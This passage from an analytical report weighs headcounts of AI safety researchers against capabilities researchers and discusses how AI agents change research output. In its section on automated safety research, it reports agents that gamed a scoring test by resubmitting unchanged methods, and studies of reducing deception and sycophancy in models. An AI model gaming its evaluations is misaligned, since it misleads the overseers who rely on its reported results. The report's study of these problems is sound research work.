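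ETO defines safety research very broadly, including security and related concerns. The ten companies with the most safety articles include the German engineering company Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A paper on how a self-driving car detects pedestrians in fog might qualify, but McAleese would probably not count the people who wrote it. Some of the gap between China's 2 percent of FTEs and 12 percent of articles therefore comes from the definition, and the rest comes from Chinese groups that he missed. The available figures don't show how much each contributes.

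ETO's *Documentation* explains that an article counts once for every country where one of its authors works, so a paper with authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. Articles without information about their authors' employers stay in the world total but may not count for any country, which makes every country's share too low. Articles with neither a title nor an abstract in English are missing altogether, which probably affects China most.

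A comparison with the previous edition is misleading. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, 30 percent with American authors and 12 percent with Chinese authors. That is about 13,500 American articles, more than the 11,829 in the newer edition. The newer edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, when American output was almost certainly higher than in 2018, so the number should have risen. ETO must have changed its data or its classification, so the apparent fall in the American share from 30 to 21 percent is weak evidence of where safety research is going.

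### Three hundred against a hundred thousand

Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely quoted essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) compared about 300 alignment researchers with plausibly 100,000 people doing capabilities research, a ratio he rounded to 300 to 1.

The 300 figure was McAleese's count of technical safety researchers from 2022. The 100,000 figure was a guess by Aschenbrenner, who noted that 30,000 people had attended ICML alone in 2021 and thought it plausible that at least 100,000 researchers worked on AI in total. He called all of them capabilities researchers, although they would include some safety researchers, as well as people who study fairness, medical imaging or the mathematics of learning.

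Todd used the same figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers in 2022, alongside an estimate of 100 alignment researchers, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. McAleese objected at the time that the number of capabilities researchers was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. That group matters most for a comparison with safety, but nobody seems to have counted it.

Aschenbrenner's essay also contains a very different ratio. OpenAI had about 400 employees, of whom about seven were on its scalable alignment team, which worked on how to control systems more capable than people. The ratio is about 57 to 1, but the 400 includes non-research staff such as lawyers and recruiters, and the seven excludes OpenAI's other safety staff.

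The table divides three of the counts from earlier sections by McAleese's 620 and by 3,000, one possible reading of "a few thousand".

| Comparison group | People | Ratio with 620 | Ratio with 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at NeurIPS 2025, whom the Carnegie Endowment studied | 25,677 | 41 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| AI authors and inventors in the United States, from the AI Index | 220,520 | 356 to 1 | 74 to 1 |
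| AI development workers in the United States, from CSET | about 519,000 | 837 to 1 | 173 to 1 |

The highest ratio is almost 100 times the lowest. CSET's group consists largely of practitioners, so comparing it with a count of safety researchers exaggerates the imbalance. NeurIPS authors are a better match, but their number is a headcount, while the 620 is a count of full-time equivalents.

The two larger groups also include only people in the United States, while the 620 work all over the world. If 60 percent of the 620 are in the United States, the ratios within the country rise to about 590 to 1 for authors and inventors and 1,400 to 1 for AI developers.

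Counting papers allows a fairer comparison, because the same rule can be applied to safety research and the rest of the field. Safety papers made up 8.3 percent of those accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026, or one for every 11 other papers. In 2019, their share at the three large conferences was 0.3 percent, or one for about every 300. A loose definition alone is hard to square with the rise, since the language model applied the same definition to every year. But researchers may have started to describe similar work as safety research once the subject became fashionable, and a model given only titles and abstracts would classify those papers as safety research.

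ETO's estimate is much lower, with safety making up about 2 percent of all AI research from 2018 to 2023. ETO covers far more than the leading conferences, including a huge number of papers that apply AI in medicine, engineering and other fields. The share also depends on the country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which covered ETO's first analysis, put the share at 5 percent for American authors between 2017 and 2021.

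Safety articles received an average of 28 citations in the edition that ended in 2023, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. So safety's share of influential AI research may be larger than its share of all AI research.

### Work that belongs on both sides

Calculating a ratio of safety to capabilities researchers means treating each person as belonging to only one group, but both kinds of research need people who can train models, design experiments and write fast, reliable code. An engineer who can find out why a training run failed is useful to both an interpretability team and a team building a larger model.

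The counts also define safety research differently. McAleese defines it by employer and ETO by topic. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, defines it by purpose, covering technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. A researcher at an ordinary university who makes models more robust because a car company funds the work would count under ETO's definition but not the other two.

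Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how much the choice of what to count as safety research can matter. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. Aschenbrenner describes it as the method all the leading companies used to align their models, including ChatGPT. The same training can teach a model to refuse to help design a weapon and to write a better business plan. It also makes models more helpful, and therefore easier to sell.

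Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs at AI companies do this and similar work "in some sense", which it lists under iterative alignment. Adding 500 people to McAleese's 620 would lower the number of NeurIPS authors per safety researcher from 41 to 23. People disagree about whether they belong in the count. Aschenbrenner argues that the method will fail once models become too capable for people to judge their answers, so someone who cares mainly about that problem might leave most of them out.

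Other safety methods have a similar double use. Interpretability is the largest topic among the conference safety papers, with 657 of the 2,328. It may help researchers detect deception, but knowing how a model works can also help them improve it. Developers can use a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack both to identify a danger and to measure progress on difficult programming tasks.

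Some researchers count work on new kinds of AI as safety work if they expect those systems to be easier to align. According to a passage in the LessWrong discussion of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, this view is not unusual among academics. Under that definition, two people could develop the same system, and only the one who expected it to be easier to align would count as a safety researcher.

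### Would a larger pool help safety?

Aschenbrenner saw hope in the large general pool. He thought that alignment was becoming an ordinary machine learning problem on which researchers could run experiments, and that excellent people from the rest of the field could therefore contribute. A commenter on LessWrong drew a similar conclusion from the ratio, arguing that because so few people were working on the problem, the lack of a solution did not show that it was unsolvable.

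A small shift of researchers into safety could matter. If one percent of the authors at NeurIPS 2025 moved to full-time safety research, McAleese's count of 620 would grow by 257, or 41 percent, while the rest of the field would barely shrink. A government or funder that wanted more safety research could then recruit from machine learning in general.

But a reserve of other AI researchers helps safety only if some of them move into it. If a country attracted 1,000 more researchers and their work divided like the papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026, about 83 would work on safety and 917 on everything else. The country would do more safety research, but the balance between safety and other work would stay the same, and AI systems would probably improve faster. The balance would shift towards safety only if more than 8.3 percent of the newcomers chose it.

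People who think safety research mainly needs more experiments may still welcome the extra 83, but those who think it has to stay ahead of capabilities have less reason to, because faster progress leaves less time to use the results. Laws, safety standards and public understanding do not develop faster just because there are more researchers.

Some critics go further and argue that even people trained for safety have mostly helped capabilities. They say alignment work has improved AI products and given companies a reason to claim that the danger is under control. One reader replied to Aschenbrenner that alignment might be impossible in principle, and that hope of a solution encourages the industry to continue. How much safety work has helped capabilities is very uncertain. The widespread use of human feedback shows that safety methods can have great commercial value, but companies had strong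 reasons to make their models useful whether or not anyone called the work alignment.

There is little evidence on how many researchers switch to safety from other areas of AI. The conference data suggest that mainstream research has moved towards safety, since the number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026 and most of the recent ones have no link to a safety organisation. Some of the people who wrote them must have worked on other subjects before, while others were probably students who chose safety as their first topic. Nobody seems to have separated the two groups. A researcher could do so by checking how many of the people who published only non-safety papers at NeurIPS in 2022 had written a safety paper by 2026.

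MATS's figure of 80 percent shows that most people who complete a selective safety programme stay in the field, but it does not show how many of them came from capabilities research or would have worked on safety anyway. The trial that Schons and colleagues ran with consulting firms came closer to testing the reserve, and only three of the eight firms earned an unconditional recommendation.

People also move out of safety into other work. If a fifth of the fellows who finish in 2026 end up outside safety, that is 400 to 500 people with recent training in AI research, some of whom will presumably join capabilities teams. They would add less than 2 percent to the number of NeurIPS authors, so the risk of training capabilities researchers is a weak argument against the fellowships. The objection is stronger for programmes that teach general machine learning skills without a focus on safety,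 because far more of their graduates are likely to go into other work.

### From small numbers to neglect

Philanthropic funders use small headcounts to argue that safety is neglected. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, chooses causes partly by how little attention they get from others. The argument assumes that research has diminishing returns because the first researchers take up the most promising projects, so one more person achieves more in a small field than in a crowded one.

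80,000 Hours makes the argument most explicitly, comparing the few thousand people working on the risks of advanced AI with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Hilton's count of 400 FTEs likewise appeared under the heading "Neglectedness estimate". Olson (2026) made a related case in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, writing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

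This argument depends heavily on which count is used. In a common simple model, the total value of research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *N*, so one more person adds value in proportion to 1/*N*. If 620 people work on technical safety, the next one adds almost five times as much as if 3,000 do. A funder who relied on McAleese's list when the true number was 3,000 would overestimate the value of each new researcher by that factor, although safety could still be the better choice if the problem were important enough.

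This calculation doesn't use the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. With 620 safety researchers, the formula gives the same value for adding one more whether the rest of the field has 25,000 people or 500,000. The size of the rest of the field matters if it determines how soon dangerous systems arrive, but counts of NeurIPS authors or software developers are poor evidence of that.

The simple model also assumes that the next person can find useful work straight away. Junior researchers need supervision, and safety organisations report a shortage of senior people who can provide it. Some fellowships with thousands of applicants accept fewer people than they have room for. Funders are short of people too. Between 30 and 60 people in the world decide on AI safety grants, and some of them say they pass over promising projects because they have no time to assess them. For now, adding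 one experienced research manager or grantmaker may therefore produce more safety research than adding several new graduates, even though it increases the headcount by less.

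## Whether headcount still predicts research output

A headcount can predict research output only if more researchers reliably produce more research. Economists usually find that progress rises by a smaller proportion than the number of researchers. The gain from adding researchers also depends on computing power and, increasingly, on AI agents.

### How researchers turn into progress

Economists describe the link with an "idea production function". In the form that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses,

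growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β).

*A* is the level of technology. For AI software, it could be the amount of useful work that developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. *S* is research effort, measured most simply as the number of full-time researchers. The constant α sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at lower values some of them duplicate or hold up each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology improves.

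If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of technological progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. In the Carnegie Endowment's data for 2025, 19 percent more NeurIPS authors worked in China than in the United States. That lead would make Chinese research only 9 percent faster than American research if the two groups were alike in every other way.

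The 41 percent increase is also temporary. If β is 1, the rate of progress returns to its old level once technology is 41 percent better than when the new researchers arrived, so steady progress requires more and more researchers.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose substantially across industries, products and companies, while progress per researcher fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. By the time of the study, sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Anyone predicting progress from the number of chip researchers would have expected chips to improve 18 times as fast.

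The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, expresses doubt that this is the right benchmark. A team that adds 10 units a year to a technology at level 100 achieves 10 percent growth. If it still adds 10 units a year when the technology reaches level 1,000, growth is only 1 percent.

Falling productivity per researcher is also compatible with an excellent return on research. If chip density doubled every two years for 44 years, it rose about four-million-fold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. When progress is steady, the formula implies that

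λ / β = (growth rate of *A*) / (growth rate of *S*).

In their survey *Estimating Idea Production*, Epoch AI researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe the ratio of output doublings to researcher doublings as one way to estimate the returns to research. For chips, this ratio is about 5, so chip density doubled roughly five times for each doubling of the number of researchers.

The ratio matters particularly for AI software, because better AI software can do more research. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers and computing power did not hold them back, a ratio above 1 would let progress speed itself up, while a ratio below 1 would make each improvement lead to a smaller one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, say that the Epoch AI estimates make a ratio above 1 possible, but that the evidence is imperfect and differs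 between areas.

Whether headcount still predicts research output depends on how researchers measure effort. In one invented example, AI software becomes three times as efficient every year.

| Measure of research effort | Growth in a year | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | 50% | 2.7 |
| Research spending | 100% | 1.6 |
| Computing power for experiments | 300% | 0.8 |

All three inputs could easily grow at these rates in the same company. An economist would conclude that progress could speed itself up if they counted only people, and that it could not if they counted only computing power.

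### Whether people can make up for missing chips

Researchers and computing power are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if neither is much use without the other. Suppose a laboratory has 10 researchers and enough computing power for 10 experiments a month. If every experiment needs one researcher, hiring 10 more people doesn't increase output. But if the new people can spot bad ideas in advance, or test them on small models first, the laboratory learns more from the same computing power.

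The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. The two are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how research effort changes when a laboratory adds labour but not computing power. Effort starts at 1, and the formula gives both inputs equal weight.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
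|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If research labour doubles, σ makes little difference unless it is close to zero, so it is a minor problem when comparing countries with similar headcounts. It would matter a great deal if AI agents multiplied research labour by 100.

When σ is 1, labour's share of costs is a reasonable guide to its importance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a share of about 70 percent, based on US spending on research and development. Labour's share is smaller at the leading AI companies. If that share is 40 percent, near the middle of the Council of Economic Advisers' range, and λ is again 0.5, doubling the staff without adding chips speeds up progress by 15 percent instead of 41 percent.

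Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

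Their second model, which counts experiments near the size of the best current models instead of units of computing power, gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that the two inputs are perfect complements.

The two models give different results from the same spending data because they measure the price of computing power differently. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. Buyers do this when a substitute gets cheaper, or when a complement they cannot do without gets more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls by nine-tenths while the newest AI models need 100 times as many calculations, an experiment on the scale of those models costs ten times as much. The baseline model uses the price per calculation, which fell, so it treats computing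 power as a substitute for researchers. The second model uses the price of an experiment on the scale of the newest AI models, which rose, so it treats computing power as a complement.

The better model depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which cannot be determined from these data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing as a share of training computing for only one company in one year, and applied it to every company and year. That makes the number of large experiments the same throughout, so the second estimate mostly reflects changes in staff numbers and prices. The staff numbers also include people in operations and product teams. The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. Another method reduced it to 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu call qualitatively similar even though it implies complements rather than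 substitutes.

### AI agents as research labour

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems had contributed no research labour before 2025, an assumption that cannot be made for 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, estimated that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked.

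OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. The table combines the two reports, using the later figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
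| Tasks of four to eight human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Daily AI use, median researcher | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Daily AI use, 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Agent running time per researcher, in eight-hour days | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |

The median OpenAI researcher's AI use costs more than the median research scientist at Meta earned in 2025, about $1,600 per working day. But OpenAI valued this use at the list prices outside customers pay, and its own costs are probably lower.

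The agents' success also varied by task. Between August and mid-October, they completed an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. If agents complete 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 percent would lift the overall completion rate from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, especially since the September report describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Better agents probably account for much of the increase.

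Running time is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did, but a survey of 101 people in the November report can be used to make a rough estimate. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If a team at 60 percent strength with agents is worth as much as a full team without them, the agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.67. They would then add two-thirds of a researcher's day for every 5.7 days they run, which makes an agent's day worth about 12 percent of a person's. This estimate combines a median opinion with an average running time, and people may misjudge how much agents help them. Still, it suggests that counting the agents as 5.7 extra researchers would greatly exaggerate their contribution.

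In the same survey, the median researcher would give up only 30 percent of the team's computing power to keep the agents. This suggests that losing a given percentage of computing power would hurt these teams more than losing the same percentage of their members.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. With λ at 0.5, a company without agents would need 3.6 times as much research effort to match that speedup. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

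### Automated safety research

Agents have done well at safety research when they can use a test to check whether they have succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures to reduce in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sharing the results. In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

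For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the people had about four. If both groups' ideas were equally good on average and normally distributed, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four would be 1.0 above it. An agent's typical idea may therefore be no better than a person's. But a laboratory with a reliable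 test needs only one good method, and agents can try many cheaply.

In a part of the experiment more relevant to the value of experienced staff, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents still drew on human ideas, since they had a survey of published research and people had chosen the tests. But on problems like these, a shortage of experienced people to suggest directions no longer seems to be much of an obstacle.

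Even here, someone has to check the agents' work. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure.

Much safety research has no comparable test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on questions whose answers are hard to check could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then be wrongly confident that a system was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

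In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which research is worth doing. They had a model write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

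Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs were among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, probably fewer than it would have got by guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence for a possible explanation, which is that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it.

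Human judgement is also an uncertain standard. The researchers agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident answers. On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, a laboratory would have little reason to trust these models to choose its safety projects.

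### Fewer people, or the right people

Headcounts may predict research output less well than they used to, since a small team with many AI agents may do what once took a much larger one. A small group of people may also matter more than before, because agents can do the routine work but someone still has to choose the problems and recognise wrong answers.

AI agents can make the number of programmers a poor predictor of a team's research capacity while making the number of people with good judgement a better one. Suppose a project takes 80 days of coding and running experiments, and 20 days of choosing directions and judging results. If agents cut the 80 days to 4, the project takes 24 days instead of 100, and even unlimited agents could not bring it below 20. Hiring another programmer would then save very little time, but hiring someone who could take over half of the 20 days' work would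 save up to 10 days.

This would change if agents learned to do the judging. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of complementary tasks, where the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. In the example, cutting the human part from 20 days to 5 would raise the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 20 times. By design, the model excludes shortages of computing power for experiments, which could lower that maximum.

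At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, and in August high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. In interviews for the November report, staff criticised the agents' research judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans, but they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

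The benchmark *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely research proposals by AI agents match the papers that human researchers published in 2026. Agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature up to 2025. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers, though the agents were better at finding the directions researchers would pursue than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers would use. But an agent whose ideas were better than the field's would also score badly on this measure.

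The number of experienced people already seems a poor guide to how much a laboratory can do when its results can be tested reliably. In research that is hard to check, including much of AI safety, a shortage of people with good judgement is probably still the main limit. That could change within a few years, so a funder should be careful about planning a ten-year training programme around that shortage.

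Headcount is least reliable for comparing the research output of groups when only one of them has AI agents. At OpenAI, agent use comes to $2,400 a day per researcher, or about $600,000 a year, which few university departments could pay. Even within OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile use almost ten times as much AI as the median researcher.

### What to publish alongside a headcount

Several other measures would help to show how much work a given number of researchers can do.

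| Measure | Who could publish it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing power per researcher | AI companies, universities, national statistical offices | Companies may draw the line between research and product training differently |
| AI spending per researcher | AI companies, universities, research funders | Spending can change because prices do |
| Share of tasks that agents complete unaided | AI companies, outside testers | People change which tasks they delegate |
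| Working time by research area | AI companies | Companies may define safety research differently |

Computing power per researcher is probably the most useful figure to add to headcount when comparing countries or companies, because it would show where more staff could run more experiments. If companies published it every year, economists could also repeat Whitfill and Wu's analysis without assuming that every company divides its computing power the same way.

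Data on AI spending is easier to collect but harder to interpret. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated a trend for Epoch AI from OpenAI's figures, which shows that outsiders can use such data. The trend cannot last long, because after another year of monthly doubling the median researcher would use nearly $10 million of AI a day. OpenAI says part of the recent increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, which raises spending without necessarily producing more research.

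Task completion rates come closer to measuring useful work. They would be more reliable if an outside tester gave each new generation of agents the same tasks, so that changes in delegation could not affect the result. The tester would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them as they became too easy.

None of these three measures separates safety from capabilities research, but records of working time could. OpenAI estimated that the number of workweeks contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. It attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Similar figures from every large company would allow a better comparison of safety and capabilities research than a list of safety organisations.

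OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track publicly how much of the work of developing new AI is done by AI. On LessWrong, a member of the team behind *Research acceleration* asked other companies to release similar data. Companies that report voluntarily can choose the figures that suit them, and outside assessors depend on what a company will disclose, as METR found at Anthropic. National statistical offices already survey employers about research staff and could add questions on computing power and AI spending.

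They would also need to specify who counts as a researcher. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so its figure of $2,400 a day is not comparable with spending per NeurIPS author, or with figures from a company that counts only the people who design experiments.
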